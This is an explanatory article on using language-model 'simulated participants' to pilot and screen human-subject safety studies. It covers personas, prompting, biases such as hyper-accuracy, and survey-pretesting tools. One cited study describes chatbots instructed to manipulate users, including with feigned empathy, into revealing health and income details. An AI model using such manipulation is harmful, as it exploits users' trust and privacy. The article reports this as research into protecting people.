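# Simulated participants for piloting and screening human-subject safety studies

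## What simulated participants are and what a safety study needs from them

A simulated participant is a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that a researcher prompts or trains to answer a study as a person would. The researcher gives the model the text a human participant would read, usually with a persona (a description of a person, such as their age, job, political views and past answers), and records the model's reply as data. A set of simulated participants built to represent a human population is called a silicon sample. The model together with its prompts, personas and settings is called the simulator.

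Social scientists began using simulated participants in 2022, at first for opinion surveys and classic psychology experiments. The method also suits researchers who study how AI systems affect people. Before paying anyone to take part, they can run the study on a model and use the results to fix the materials, decide how many people to recruit, or choose which versions of the study to run.

### Studies that put people in front of an AI system

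A human-subject safety study is an experiment that exposes people to an AI system and measures whether the system harms or misleads them, or whether a safeguard protects them. These studies often measure reliance on wrong answers. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's responses. Participants completed three kinds of timed task with access to a search engine, and the researchers measured how much of the misinformation appeared in the work they submitted.

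Persuasion studies usually compare beliefs before and after a conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants stated a belief, saw either a general warning or no warning, talked for at least three exchanges with a model that was trying to change their mind, and then stated the belief again. Other experiments, such as those in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), measure behaviour as well as attitudes, because a treatment that changes one does not always change the other.

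Studies of disclosure measure how much private information people give away. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built 12 chatbots by combining four sets of instructions with three language models, and randomly assigned each of 502 people to one of them. Chatbots instructed to extract personal data collected significantly more of it than ordinary ones. Participants trusted the version that offered empathy and reassurance about as much as the ordinary chatbots, yet it collected more of their data. *Disclose with Care* (2026) compares three interview chatbots in a study of 188 people. An AI editing aid that helped participants revise their transcripts at the end reduced the identifying information they disclosed.

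### Why people are the scarce input

Pilots and discarded responses added time and expense to the disclosure experiment. Zhan and colleagues ran five pilot batches with 130 people before the main study, to find bugs, rewrite the chatbots' instructions and test the questionnaire. They then recruited 600 participants at 4 dollars each for about 20 minutes, and had to discard 98: 60 failed an attention check, 30 barely used the chatbot and 8 gave the same answer down the page. The 2,400 dollars in payments therefore yielded 502 usable records, at about 4.80 dollars each before any platform fees. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), a study of political dialogue with a chatbot, lost a larger share, removing 27% of the complete submissions from its first session after quality checks.

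Ethics review adds work that extra funding can't speed up. A participant who knows that a chatbot is trying to collect personal data will behave differently, so Zhan and colleagues at first told people only that the study was about their experience of the chatbot. Their review board had to approve this. At the end, the researchers explained the full purpose and let participants withdraw their data. They also ran every model on university machines, so no outside company received the conversations.

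A study of a harmful system also has to expose some participants to the harm. People in the disclosure experiment told malicious chatbots about their health and income, and people in the reliance experiment absorbed false information. Each added condition exposes more people. Simulated participants remove that exposure, which for many safety researchers may be a better reason to use them than the savings.

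### The terms, and a running example

A condition, or arm, is one version of the treatment in an experiment. The control is the condition without the treatment, and researchers compare the others against it. They put the difference between two conditions on a common scale by dividing it by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. The result is the effect size, d. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation with a chatbot moved people 0.49 points on a five-point scale. The effect size was d = 0.36, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had about a tenth of that effect.

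Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Zhan and colleagues chose 95% power for a medium-sized effect, which required at least 39 people per chatbot, and said they were not interested in small effects. Detecting small effects takes many more people, since halving the effect size roughly quadruples the number required.

A pilot is a small or simulated run that researchers do before the main study to improve it or decide how large it should be. A screen is a rule that uses simulated results to decide which conditions people will see. It produces a false positive when it keeps a condition that has no effect in people, and a false negative when it drops one that would have had an effect.

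An example with invented numbers illustrates these terms. A team wants to reduce people's reliance on wrong chatbot answers, and it has 20 candidate warning designs and one control with no warning. Varying the wording and timing of a few types of warning soon produces that many designs. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the human studies and found that general warnings, which are among the easiest to deploy, had the weakest and most mixed effects. Source citations and descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers with 52 respondents, calls for comparing fixed disclaimers with warnings tied to specific claims and with interactive prompts to verify.

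The smallest effect the team cares about is d = 0.2. If the number of wrong answers participants adopt, out of ten, has a standard deviation of 2.5, then d = 0.2 means half a wrong answer fewer per person. The usual 80% power requires roughly 400 people per condition at 10 dollars each, so testing all 21 conditions would cost over 80,000 dollars. The team instead runs the 20 designs on simulated participants, keeps the 5 with the largest simulated effects, and tests those and the control on people for about 24,000 dollars.

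Suppose that four of the 20 designs would work in people, the other 16 would do nothing, and the screen keeps two of the four. The 15 dropped designs then include two false negatives, and the five kept designs include three false positives. The human study adds its own misses, because at 80% power it fails to detect one in five real effects of d = 0.2.

A false negative in this example would lead a team to miss a safeguard that works, or a harm if the conditions being tested were hazards. If a team had screened the disclosure chatbots on a simulator that did not respond to sympathy, it might well have dropped the empathetic version, which real people trusted while the chatbot collected their data.

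### From silicon samples to pilot studies

Researchers have proposed trying studies on a model first for as long as silicon samples have existed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the term in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They turned the survey answers of real Americans into short first-person backstories and had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, continue the text. In one of their studies, which cost 29 dollars to simulate, 2,107 simulated people each listed words to describe Democrats and Republicans. Human judges attributed 61.2% of the model's lists to a person, compared with 61.7% of the lists people had written.

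Argyle and colleagues already suggested that researchers could pilot question wording and triage measures this way before collecting human data, provided they first establish the model's "algorithmic fidelity" in the domain. This means that the relationships among attitudes, ideas and backgrounds in the model's output mirror those in human groups. The paper's own evidence came from US politics.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) gave a reason to expect less from simulations of experiments than from simulations of political opinion. Internet text is full of links between demographics and political opinion, they noted, but people's actions in experiments sometimes contradict what they say. They simulated four well-known experiments, in which people bargained, parsed confusing sentences, were ordered to give electric shocks, and estimated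 quantities as a crowd. The largest model reproduced the established finding in the first three. In the fourth, most of the participants simulated by recent models gave perfectly correct figures for obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium, which Aher and colleagues called a "hyper-accuracy distortion". This is a problem for a study of reliance, because someone who already knows the right answer has little reason to accept a wrong one. They too noted that a simulation could precede a costly human experiment and inform its design.

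Economists have proposed the same use. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) compared language models to *Homo economicus*, the simplified rational agent of economic theory, which is a partly wrong model of people but can still be useful. They named piloting as the most obvious application. In minutes and for very little money, a researcher can explore many settings of an experiment, check whether the answers depend on the exact wording, and gather inputs for a power calculation. They added that the results still need to be confirmed in people. All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website documents the simulation software that accompanies their paper.

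### Replacing people, supplementing them, or choosing what they see

Researchers put simulated responses to three different uses, and the evidence that would justify one does not justify the others.

The most ambitious use is to replace people. The researcher shows that simulated and human answers agree on some tasks, then relies on the model alone for related tasks where no human answers exist. Kozlowski and Evans (2025) named this approach validate-then-simulate in *Simulating Subjects*. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that it cannot support firm conclusions about people. The test tasks may have been in the model's training data, in which case success on them is a poor guide to performance on new tasks. Small errors can also greatly distort the results when they are correlated with the variable under study. Hullman and colleagues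 cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an analysis based on them was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. In the warning example, a simulator that was slightly more cautious than people whenever a warning appeared, and accurate otherwise, would produce a false effect.

A more careful use is to supplement human answers with simulated ones. The researcher collects both for the same items, uses the human answers to estimate the model's bias, and corrects the results for it. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is one such method.

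The remaining use, which includes both piloting and screening, is to decide which studies to run on people. Hullman and colleagues, again following Kozlowski and Evans, call this simulate-then-validate. The researcher simulates many possible studies, runs the promising ones on people, and draws conclusions only from the human data.

This use has support from advocates of simulation and from researchers who object to replacing people with it. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Kozlowski and Evans, recommends cautious use now for pilot and exploratory work, where "surfacing interesting possibilities can be more important than avoiding false positives". Luke Hewitt, a Stanford researcher who has tested model predictions against published experiments, told Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, that trust in the model matters less when it only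 helps to select conditions or the wording of a question. In a May 2025 blog post, Jessica Hullman doubted that language models would ever make good substitutes for participants but saw clearer promise in piloting and planning sample sizes. Her later paper with colleagues concludes that pre-testing designs on a model "carries less risk, though efficiency gains are not guaranteed".

Screening with simulated participants is arguably low risk because the published effect is measured in people, whatever the simulator gets wrong. If the screen passes a useless warning design, testing it on about $4,000 worth of human participants will probably show that it doesn't work.

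That protection covers only the designs that people see. In the blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman has no objection to using simulation for discovery, but warns that many behavioural studies look for small effects, so a little bias can mislead, for instance when a model is more accurate on scenarios close to its training data. A screen with such a bias would favour familiar kinds of warning over new ones. Only five designs pass the screen, so a useless one that passes may displace one that works. The team will have no human data on the 15 designs it dropped, so its results won't reveal the mistake.

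## How a study protocol is turned into simulated responses

To simulate a study, researchers write its protocol as a series of messages to a language model, plus rules for what happens between them. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers on human experiments and found that two operations covered the participant's side: Show, which presents information, and Ask, which poses a question and collects the reply. Ordinary code assigns participants to conditions, repeats rounds and calculates scores.

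Published papers often leave out details that such a program needs. Liu and colleagues built a tool that drafts the program from a paper, and 12 social scientists tried it on studies they knew well. The tool flagged 98 details that needed a researcher's judgement, 4 to 15 per study, and each review took about 20 minutes.

### The steps, for one warning design

The team with 20 warning designs starts by choosing a model and its settings. It should fix the exact version, because a later version is a different simulator. It also sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. At zero, the model gives nearly the same reply every time. A 2025 study by Lyman and colleagues, listed in the research table *synthetic respondents*, found that the training that turns a model into a polite assistant suppresses minority opinions, which can make the model a worse stand-in for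 the public.

The team next writes the personas. It could draw 200 people from a national survey and describe each in a few lines. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), Maier, Rismal and colleagues at the consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive simulated ratings of 57 personal care products with and without personas, and compared them with human ratings. With personas, one model's ranking of the products reached 92% of the highest correlation that noise in the human data allowed. Without personas it reached 50%, even though the overall spread of ratings closely resembled the human spread. Screening depends on the ranking, so a team that checked only the spread would have chosen the worse simulator.

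Personas can also influence simulated answers too strongly. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center study (Smith, 2026), reports that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real respondents to a European survey and compared each simulated answer with the real respondent's. The facts in the personas explained 19% of the variation in real respondents' answers, but in two models they produced variation equal to 47% and 62% of the total variation in those answers.

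The team then writes the prompt. For one warning design, it could read:

> You are taking part in an online study. You are 46, live in Ohio and work as a school administrator. You use AI chatbots about once a week. You have ten minutes to answer ten questions, and a chatbot has suggested an answer to each. A notice above its suggestions reads: "This assistant is often wrong about dates. Check them before you use them." Question 4: In what year did the Suez Canal open? The chatbot suggests 1874. Write only the answer you would submit.

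The control prompt is identical except that it omits the notice. Any current model can supply the canal's opening date, 1869, so the simulated administrator may well answer correctly in both conditions. Every warning would then appear to have no effect. Aher and colleagues described this as the hyper-accuracy problem. The team could reduce it by asking about an invented document whose contents can't be in the model's training data.

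Researchers can collect a model's answer in several ways, and software such as *QSTN* (2025) offers the main ones. They can read off the probability that the model assigns to each option, make it choose one, make it state a probability for each, or let it write freely and classify the text afterwards. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods over 32 million simulated answers to political surveys in the United States and Germany. Forcing a choice generally matched individuals' answers best, while stated probabilities best matched the distribution of answers in a group. Methods that read the model's internal probabilities often gave different answers when the researchers reordered or relabelled the options. Asking the model to reason first did not consistently help.

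When Maier and colleagues asked models to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a product, the models mostly replied 3, while most people had answered 4 or 5. The researchers then had the model write a sentence about whether it would buy the product, and used a second program to measure how close the sentence's meaning was to each of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. With GPT-4o, similarity to the distribution of human ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The ranking of products improved much less, from about 80% of the attainable correlation to 90%. A screen, which mainly needs a ranking, would therefore gain less from this method than a survey that needs realistic percentages.

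The warning study measures behavior, specifically how many of the chatbot's wrong answers each simulated participant submits, so the team needs free-text responses and a scoring rule.

Fifty runs of the Ohio administrator give a steadier estimate of one simulated person's answer, but they do not simulate more people. In a repeat test, Suchecki and Florès found that variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among people that their personas left unexplained. Some inconsistency is realistic, since people also change their answers when asked again. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) therefore compares a simulator's consistency with that of people who answered twice, and counts both too much and too little agreement as errors.

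Finally, the team compares the 21 conditions. It can put the same persona through all of them with no memory of the others, which would be impossible with a person. The 200 personas yield 4,200 simulated participants and, at ten questions each, 42,000 answers. The team calculates d for each design against the control. Simulated answers usually vary too little, which makes the standard deviation too small and d too large.

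### Variants and what each needs

A demographic persona is the easiest kind to build because it needs only a table of population characteristics. A digital twin is a persona built from one real person's earlier answers, sometimes to hundreds of questions, so the team needs that person's consent to use them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes four levels of detail: the full record, a summary of it, demographics alone, and an empty persona.

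Even with the extra detail, twins predict individuals' answers with limited accuracy. Suchecki and Florès cite 19 preregistered studies in which twins' answers correlated at about 0.2 with those of the people they copied. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and scored how well the simulated answers reproduced the patterns in a workplace survey. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical method that used only other employees' answers, with no language model, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same people scored 0.89. However, the statistical method cannot predict responses to a warning that nobody has seen yet, which is what a screen has to do. A screen also needs the average response to each design more than any one person's answer, so a poor match to individuals does not rule twins out.

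Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on records of what people did. It needs a large set of human responses, a model the team can train, and a test on material held out of training. The records also have to resemble the new study, because a model trained on purchases may be no better than the original model at predicting how people respond to a chatbot's warning. A team can also fine-tune on its own pilot data.

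Some agents take the study through its actual software. The model receives screenshots or the page's code and returns clicks and keystrokes, so the team needs a working version of the study and a program that controls a browser. This is the only variant that uses the page participants will see. In a text simulation, the model receives a warning along with every other sentence, while a person may never notice the same warning in small grey type. A text simulation could therefore favour a design that fails on screen, or reject one that works because of where the warning appears. An agent that reads the page's code has the same weakness, since the code includes the full text of the warning.

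Studies of persuasion and disclosure need a simulated user who can hold a conversation. One model plays the participant, the AI under test replies, and a program passes messages between them. The participant needs a goal, a memory of the conversation and a rule for when to stop. In a study like Zhan and colleagues' disclosure experiment, it would also need invented details about its health and income to disclose. Liu and colleagues' programs keep the conversation in memory by default, but a researcher can turn this off for a single question. Unlike with a human participant, the researcher can then measure a belief halfway through a conversation without the question affecting what follows.

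### When the treatment changes more than the treatment

Random assignment works in human experiments because participants' traits are set before they are assigned to a condition. Shoppers randomly shown a high price have, on average, the same income and shopping history as those shown a low one. For a simulated shopper, the prompt specifies only some traits, and the model fills in the rest based on what usually goes together in its training text. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed that changing the treatment can change the traits the model fills in.

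Gui and Toubia varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the regular price and asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to fill in missing details. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product. Gui and Toubia then asked simulated shoppers and 991 people whether they would buy. The people were less willing to buy as the price rose, but the simulated shoppers became more willing at first and then less willing, even when the price of zero was excluded. Using the simulation to screen for discounts that raise sales could have ruled out some that work, because the model's assumptions about other details changed with the price.

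Adding a warning could also lead the model to simulate a more careful participant or a harder quiz. The simulated effect would then combine the effect of the warning with the effects of those changes. A lower opinion of the chatbot should count as part of the warning's effect, because that is one of the ways a real warning works.

The usual remedy is to fix the respondent's characteristics, so that the same people appear in every condition. Gui and Toubia gave the model 500 personas per product, and its demand curve improved but still did not match the human one. They then also fixed the setting by stating a competitor's price. In one example, simulated shoppers now bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than its competitor, and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't look at the competing price, but the prompt had made it prominent. Adding traits to the personas also helped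 only up to a point. As the researchers increased the number of characteristics from 14 to 30, the error in predicted purchases first fell and then rose.

In the warning study, the team might tell every simulated participant that the chatbot gets one answer in five wrong, so that the model can't infer a different error rate from each warning. But real users don't know that figure, and supplying it removes much of what they could learn from a warning. A warning that works by lowering people's trust in the chatbot would look useless, and the team would screen it out.

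Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous question. "The price is $4; would you buy?" can mean either of two things:

- P(Y | do(D)): the chance of a purchase, Y, when a researcher sets the price, D, and everything else stays the same.
- P(Y | D): the chance of a purchase when the price happens to be D, along with whatever usually accompanies such a price.

The two questions have different answers, and no model can give both in reply to one prompt. An experimenter wants the answer to the first, but training text mostly reflects the second. Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price is random and its range. This reduced the error in every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. In GPT-4o mini, the average error in the predicted chance of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still large.

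The revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers' behaviour, so some of the gain may come from that change. Fine-tuning on the human answers for other kinds of product helped far more, reducing the error to 0.13, or to 0.11 when both the training and the test prompts described the experiment.

Describing the experiment to the model carries its own risk in a safety study, because a model told that the study tests warnings may predict that they work, as published studies usually find. Gui and Toubia's grocery-price example is a poor test of this risk, since everyone expects people to buy less when prices rise.

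### How much depends on the researcher's choices

Every step above allows more than one reasonable choice. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much those choices matter. The study took 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one on whether the world is just and one on gut feelings about racial groups. It simulated each person with 252 configurations, which combined nine models with different settings, amounts of demographic detail and ways of presenting the questions.

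In the human data, the two scales correlated at 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One configuration of GPT-3.5 produced a correlation of 0.24, but raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed this to −0.18. Configurations that did well on one measure often did poorly on another. Those that ranked people more accurately on the just-world scale tended to be slightly worse at recovering the correlation.

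The human benchmark was noisy. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulated samples missed the human correlation by about as much, 0.26, so it is hard to say which configurations were right. Noise in the human data does not explain why the configurations disagreed so widely with one another, since they all simulated the same 85 people.

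Cummins also reanalysed one of the original studies by Argyle and colleagues, who had GPT-3 predict a missing survey answer from a person's other answers and then compared the associations among the variables in the simulated and human data. The two sets of associations correlated at 0.72. Cummins repeated the analysis with 66 configurations on 500 of the respondents. Thirteen gave no usable result, in some cases because the model refused to guess a person's race, age or gender. The other 53 produced correlations from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. A researcher could therefore have reported either a good or a disappointing result from the same data, using equally defensible methods.

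Both of his studies simulated survey answers, so the spread in a ranking of warning designs could be smaller or larger. His advice still applies to screening: decide on the purpose, the human benchmark and the measure of success before running anything, then choose a configuration on half of the human data and test it on the other half. When he tried this with 500 respondents, the chosen configuration scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. It failed with 85 people, where the best configuration differed from the human correlation by 0.003 in the first half and by 0.38 in the second.

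A good configuration may not carry over to the next study either. The type of configuration that did best in the reanalysis ranked in the bottom third at recovering the correlation between the two scales. Cummins asks why a researcher who needs human data to check the simulator wouldn't just collect the human data. That question is hard to answer for a single small survey. Simulation is easier to justify for screening, because one check could cover many conditions, provided they are similar enough to those in the benchmark.

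Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested what researchers can establish by rerunning a simulation, which is a tempting substitute for checking it against people. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research centre blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), summarises the study. The team ran the same 123-variable survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, producing 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and recruiting three human samples.

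The method of generating respondents made a large difference to repeatability. When a single prompt produced a whole batch, results passed the test of consistency between waves 59% of the time. Generating respondents one after another raised this to 75%. A two-stage method, which first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it, reached 86%, close to the 87% for human samples. Agreement with people improved much less, and average alignment stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions. If a team ran its warning screen three times and got the same five designs each time, it would know that its simulator was stable, but the designs that work best in people could still be among the 15 it dropped.

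## Pretesting instructions, questions and stimuli

A pretest is a trial run to find faults in a study before the team pays for a full sample. In the warning study, the software might show a participant the wrong warning. Participants might misread a question or find that none of the answers fits. The quiz might be so easy that hardly anyone submits a wrong answer even without a warning, so the warnings have almost no errors to reduce. This is called a floor effect, and a ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of a scale. Participants might also fail the manipulation check, a question that tests whether they noticed the treatment. Pilots also help with planning. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) mentions using them to check that answers vary and that the subgroups a team wants to compare will be large enough.

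Finding faults requires less of a simulator than predicting an effect does, because the team can often confirm a fault by checking the materials. If a simulated participant reveals that a question assumes something false, it doesn't matter whether that participant resembled a real person. A run that finds no faults is harder to interpret, since the simulator may be unable to make the mistakes that people make.

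### Broken software and wrong routing

The simplest faults are in the program that runs the study. Thousands of simulated participants can cover far more questionnaire branches and rare combinations of answers than a pilot of 20 people. The team can then check that each participant saw the assigned warning, no question disappeared and the program saved every answer. Ordinary code that picks answers at random would also find many of these faults.

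A language model is more useful for catching questions that make no sense even though the program runs smoothly. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UnexpectedParrots*, built a tool that searches the reasoning of simulated participants for signs of faults in a study, and 12 researchers tried it on their own studies. One researcher's survey on digital finance in Ethiopia asked women who had just said they owned no phone whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. They had to choose "No", which looks like valid data. A simulated 56-year-old from rural central Ethiopia reasoned that no option really fitted, because the question presupposed a phone. The researcher had already found and fixed similar faults during fieldwork.

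The tool catches some faults while turning the written plan into a program, before any simulation starts. It stops if the plan describes a stimulus but doesn't include it, and it flags any question that should appear only after a particular free-text answer, because a program can't reliably match open text. None of this tests the web page, so to find a fault such as a button that doesn't work on a phone, the team needs an agent that takes the study in a browser, or a few people with phones.

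### Questions with more than one reading

The best way to learn how people interpret a question is to ask it and then discuss their interpretation with them in detail. In *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?*, Hinck, King and colleagues (2026) report that researchers widely recognise this but rarely do it because it takes so long.

Hazra and colleagues' tool, also called UnexpectedParrots, is an inexpensive approximation. It uses the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and does not try to match human answers. Hazra and colleagues argue that a question with four incompatible readings is defective whether people or a model produced those readings.

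The tool first builds 50 personas from the study's target population. Each has demographic traits and a short life story, which a model writes without seeing the study so that the story can't hint at the answers. One persona is a 63-year-old Japanese maker of tatami mats who left school at fifteen. GLM-5.2, an open model whose internal reasoning researchers can read, then answers as each persona, one question at a time, with a record of the previous three answers. The prompt includes instructions to weigh every option and to point out when none fits. The median piece of reasoning is 430 words long.

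A second model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, acts as the critic. For each question, it receives all the answers and reasoning, along with a list of 18 common design faults. It identifies participants who interpreted the question in the same way by reading their reasoning, without statistical clustering, then quotes them and estimates how widespread the interpretation is. After the last question, it merges its notes into a list of things the study should measure but doesn't, which Hazra and colleagues call missed opportunities. The researcher accepts or rejects each criticism, and the model rewrites the questions accordingly.

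Hazra and colleagues tested the tool on a survey experiment that one of them was preparing about labels on AI-generated content. Participants imagine a social media platform that labels such content automatically. Those in the treatment condition also learn that the detector sometimes misses AI-generated content and sometimes labels human-made content as AI-generated. Everyone then rates four posts for accuracy, trustworthiness and other qualities. The survey has 42 questions, or 112 if each row of a grid question is counted separately.

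One question asked how often people had encountered false information made with AI in the past 30 days. Simulated participants who knew little about AI reasoned that they wouldn't recognise such information, and tended to answer "Not sure". Those who knew a lot reasoned that they were good at spotting it, and tended to answer "Often". The question therefore measured confidence in detecting AI-made information rather than exposure to it. This problem wasn't visible in the distribution of answers, which looked ordinary. The revised question asks about information that people suspected was made with AI.

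For comparison, Hazra and colleagues asked an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to criticise the design without simulation. They also paid six people $25 each to take the survey and comment on every question. Four of the paper's authors, excluding the one who designed the survey, rated each criticism from 0 (wrong or irrelevant) to 3 (ignoring it could seriously damage the results).

| | Simulation and critic | Model without simulation | Human pilot |
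|---|---|---|---|
| Criticisms of existing questions | 82 | 34 | 103 |
| Average rating | 2.44 | 2.31 | 1.53 |
| Missed opportunities | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Average rating | 2.76 | 2.46 | – |

The two AI methods did not differ significantly in average quality, but simulation found 49 faults rated 2 or 3 that the other model missed, while the other model found 11 that simulation missed. On the 14 questions that all three sources criticised, the raters preferred the simulation's criticisms to both alternatives. Some of simulation's advantage may come from the newer critic, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the simulated participants contributed. Hazra and colleagues did not test whether the revised questions produced better data from people.

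The human pilot did worse partly because the comparison counted only written criticism, which most people are not trained to give. A human pilot also shows how long people take, where they quit and which instructions they ignore.

The 12 researchers who tried the tool received 521 criticisms and reviewed 440 of them. They lowered the severity of 199, raised it for 51, and carried 58% into a revision. Some distrusted the personas more than the criticisms. One complained of "a very 1980s archetype of an Indian population" but still considered the criticisms accurate, which supports the argument that an unrealistic persona can expose a real ambiguity.

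Testing with deliberately flawed questions gives a better idea of what a simulated pretest misses. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (Sturgis, Roberts and Robinson, 2026) used 20 such questions, with seven established questions as controls. The best simulated interview procedure found 75% of the known problems and raised few false alarms. Asking a model for an expert review found different kinds of problems, so it makes sense to use both methods. Results depended heavily on the prompt and the model. Testing a 20-question survey took less than an hour and cost a few dollars.

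Experts still find more problems in draft questions than language models do. In *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 applied a standard 27-point checklist to 118 draft questions, without simulated participants. It flagged an average of 3.5 problems per question, compared with 6.3 for student novices and 12.1 for an expert. It was especially weak on sensitive content, which matters in a disclosure study because people may refuse such questions or lie. On a subset of 30 questions, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 came much closer to the experts on sensitivity, flagging 31% of possible problems to their 39%, but remained well behind on answer options, at 21% to 37%. The experts agreed with one another on only 72% of the decisions, so some of their extra flags reflect taste.

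### Scales, floors and ceilings

In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulation can predict which questions will draw high or low answers. For each of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents, they gave GPT-4.1 the person's demographics and 258 earlier answers, and had it answer 22 questions that were new in the next year's survey. They registered the predictions before the survey began, so the model could not have memorised the results. A new sample of 1,161 residents then answered the same questions.

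The simulated averages ranked the questions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. On a scale from 0 to 1, they fell within 0.10 of the human average for 14 of the 22 questions. Every simulated respondent reported never cycling, and the human average was 0.95, close to the "never" end of the scale. But the simulator also wrongly predicted a floor for fear of deportation. Its average was 0.02, while the human average was 0.16 and people's answers varied nearly as much as on a typical question. A team that cut every question with a predicted floor would have dropped this one.

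Questions about knowledge gave worse results. The model predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but the true figure was 56%. Aher and colleagues found a similar problem, which they called hyper-accuracy. On a quiz where people would adopt four wrong answers out of ten, simulated participants might adopt none, and the team would wrongly conclude that the quiz was too easy.

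*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) found that every model tested favoured the last option on the list. If simulated answers cluster at one end of a scale, the team should reverse the order of the options and run the question again before blaming the scale.

### Whether people notice the treatment

A simulated participant receives the warning in its prompt and is unlikely to miss it, so a simulated pilot may not show whether people would notice the warning. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) provides some evidence of this problem from first-click tests, in which people see a picture of a web page or app, receive a task such as activating a membership, and click where they would start. The researchers used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 to repeat 12 tests that organisations had already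 run with 3,431 participants. The tests included 45 tasks and 120 follow-up questions. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, whose platform organisations use to test designs on people, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

Kuric and colleagues measured how closely models' clicks agreed with people's, but did not report how often either clicked the correct element. When GPT-4.1 simulated a whole group at once, its most popular choice matched the human one in 71% of tasks, but the distribution of clicks differed significantly in 53%. People clicked an average of 9.0 different elements per task, compared with 5.4 in the simulation. When GPT-4.1 simulated people one at a time, nearly all of them chose the same element, and the average fell to 1.2. GPT-5.2 spread its clicks a little more widely but agreed with people no better, even with step-by-step reasoning.

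The simulation missed many of the clicks that would have been most useful to a designer. People confused labels that looked similar but meant different things, and some opened the contact page when they couldn't find what they needed. The model mostly clicked one element whose wording was related to the task, whether or not it was the right one. Kuric and colleagues infer that when the correct label shares words with the task, the model will predict the designer's intention better than it predicts users' behaviour. A confusing page could then pass the test. The inference fits the clicks they describe, but without success rates it is impossible to tell how often this would happen.

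The model also had an easier task than the human participants because it never had to search the page. It could not locate elements accurately in the picture, so the researchers gave it a list of clickable elements with their labels and positions.

Some of the follow-up questions resembled manipulation checks in asking whether people had noticed a particular piece of information. The simulated answers were skewed towards yes and in several cases overestimated how many people had seen it. Kuric and colleagues suggest that the model treated "yes" as the correct answer. They give no separate figures for these questions, so the size of the error is unknown.

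Simulated participants don't get tired either. UnexpectedParrots sends each question as a separate request with only the last three answers attached, so question 112 comes with no more earlier answers than question 4. In Kuric and colleagues' tests, people skipped optional questions when they had nothing to add, and some wrote that they had given up on a task. The model always answered the optional questions. A simulated pretest would probably also have missed the failed attention checks in Zhan and colleagues' disclosure experiment.

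This can make a study worse. Several researchers who tried UnexpectedParrots turned down useful suggestions because the extra questions would have made their surveys too long. The simulation had not shown that length would be a problem.

The team could tell some simulated participants to skim or lose interest, but it would have to decide how many people skim and what they miss, which is what it needs the pretest to find out.

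### Which results the team can act on

The team can correct a fault without recruiting anyone if it can confirm the fault by reading the materials or running the program. Such faults include wrong routing, missing stimuli, contradictory instructions, questions that ask two things at once and answer lists with an obvious gap. The team can also rewrite a warning if simulated participants who received the full text still misstate its meaning, since people who only glance at it are unlikely to do better. The new wording is a new treatment, so earlier simulated results for that design no longer apply.

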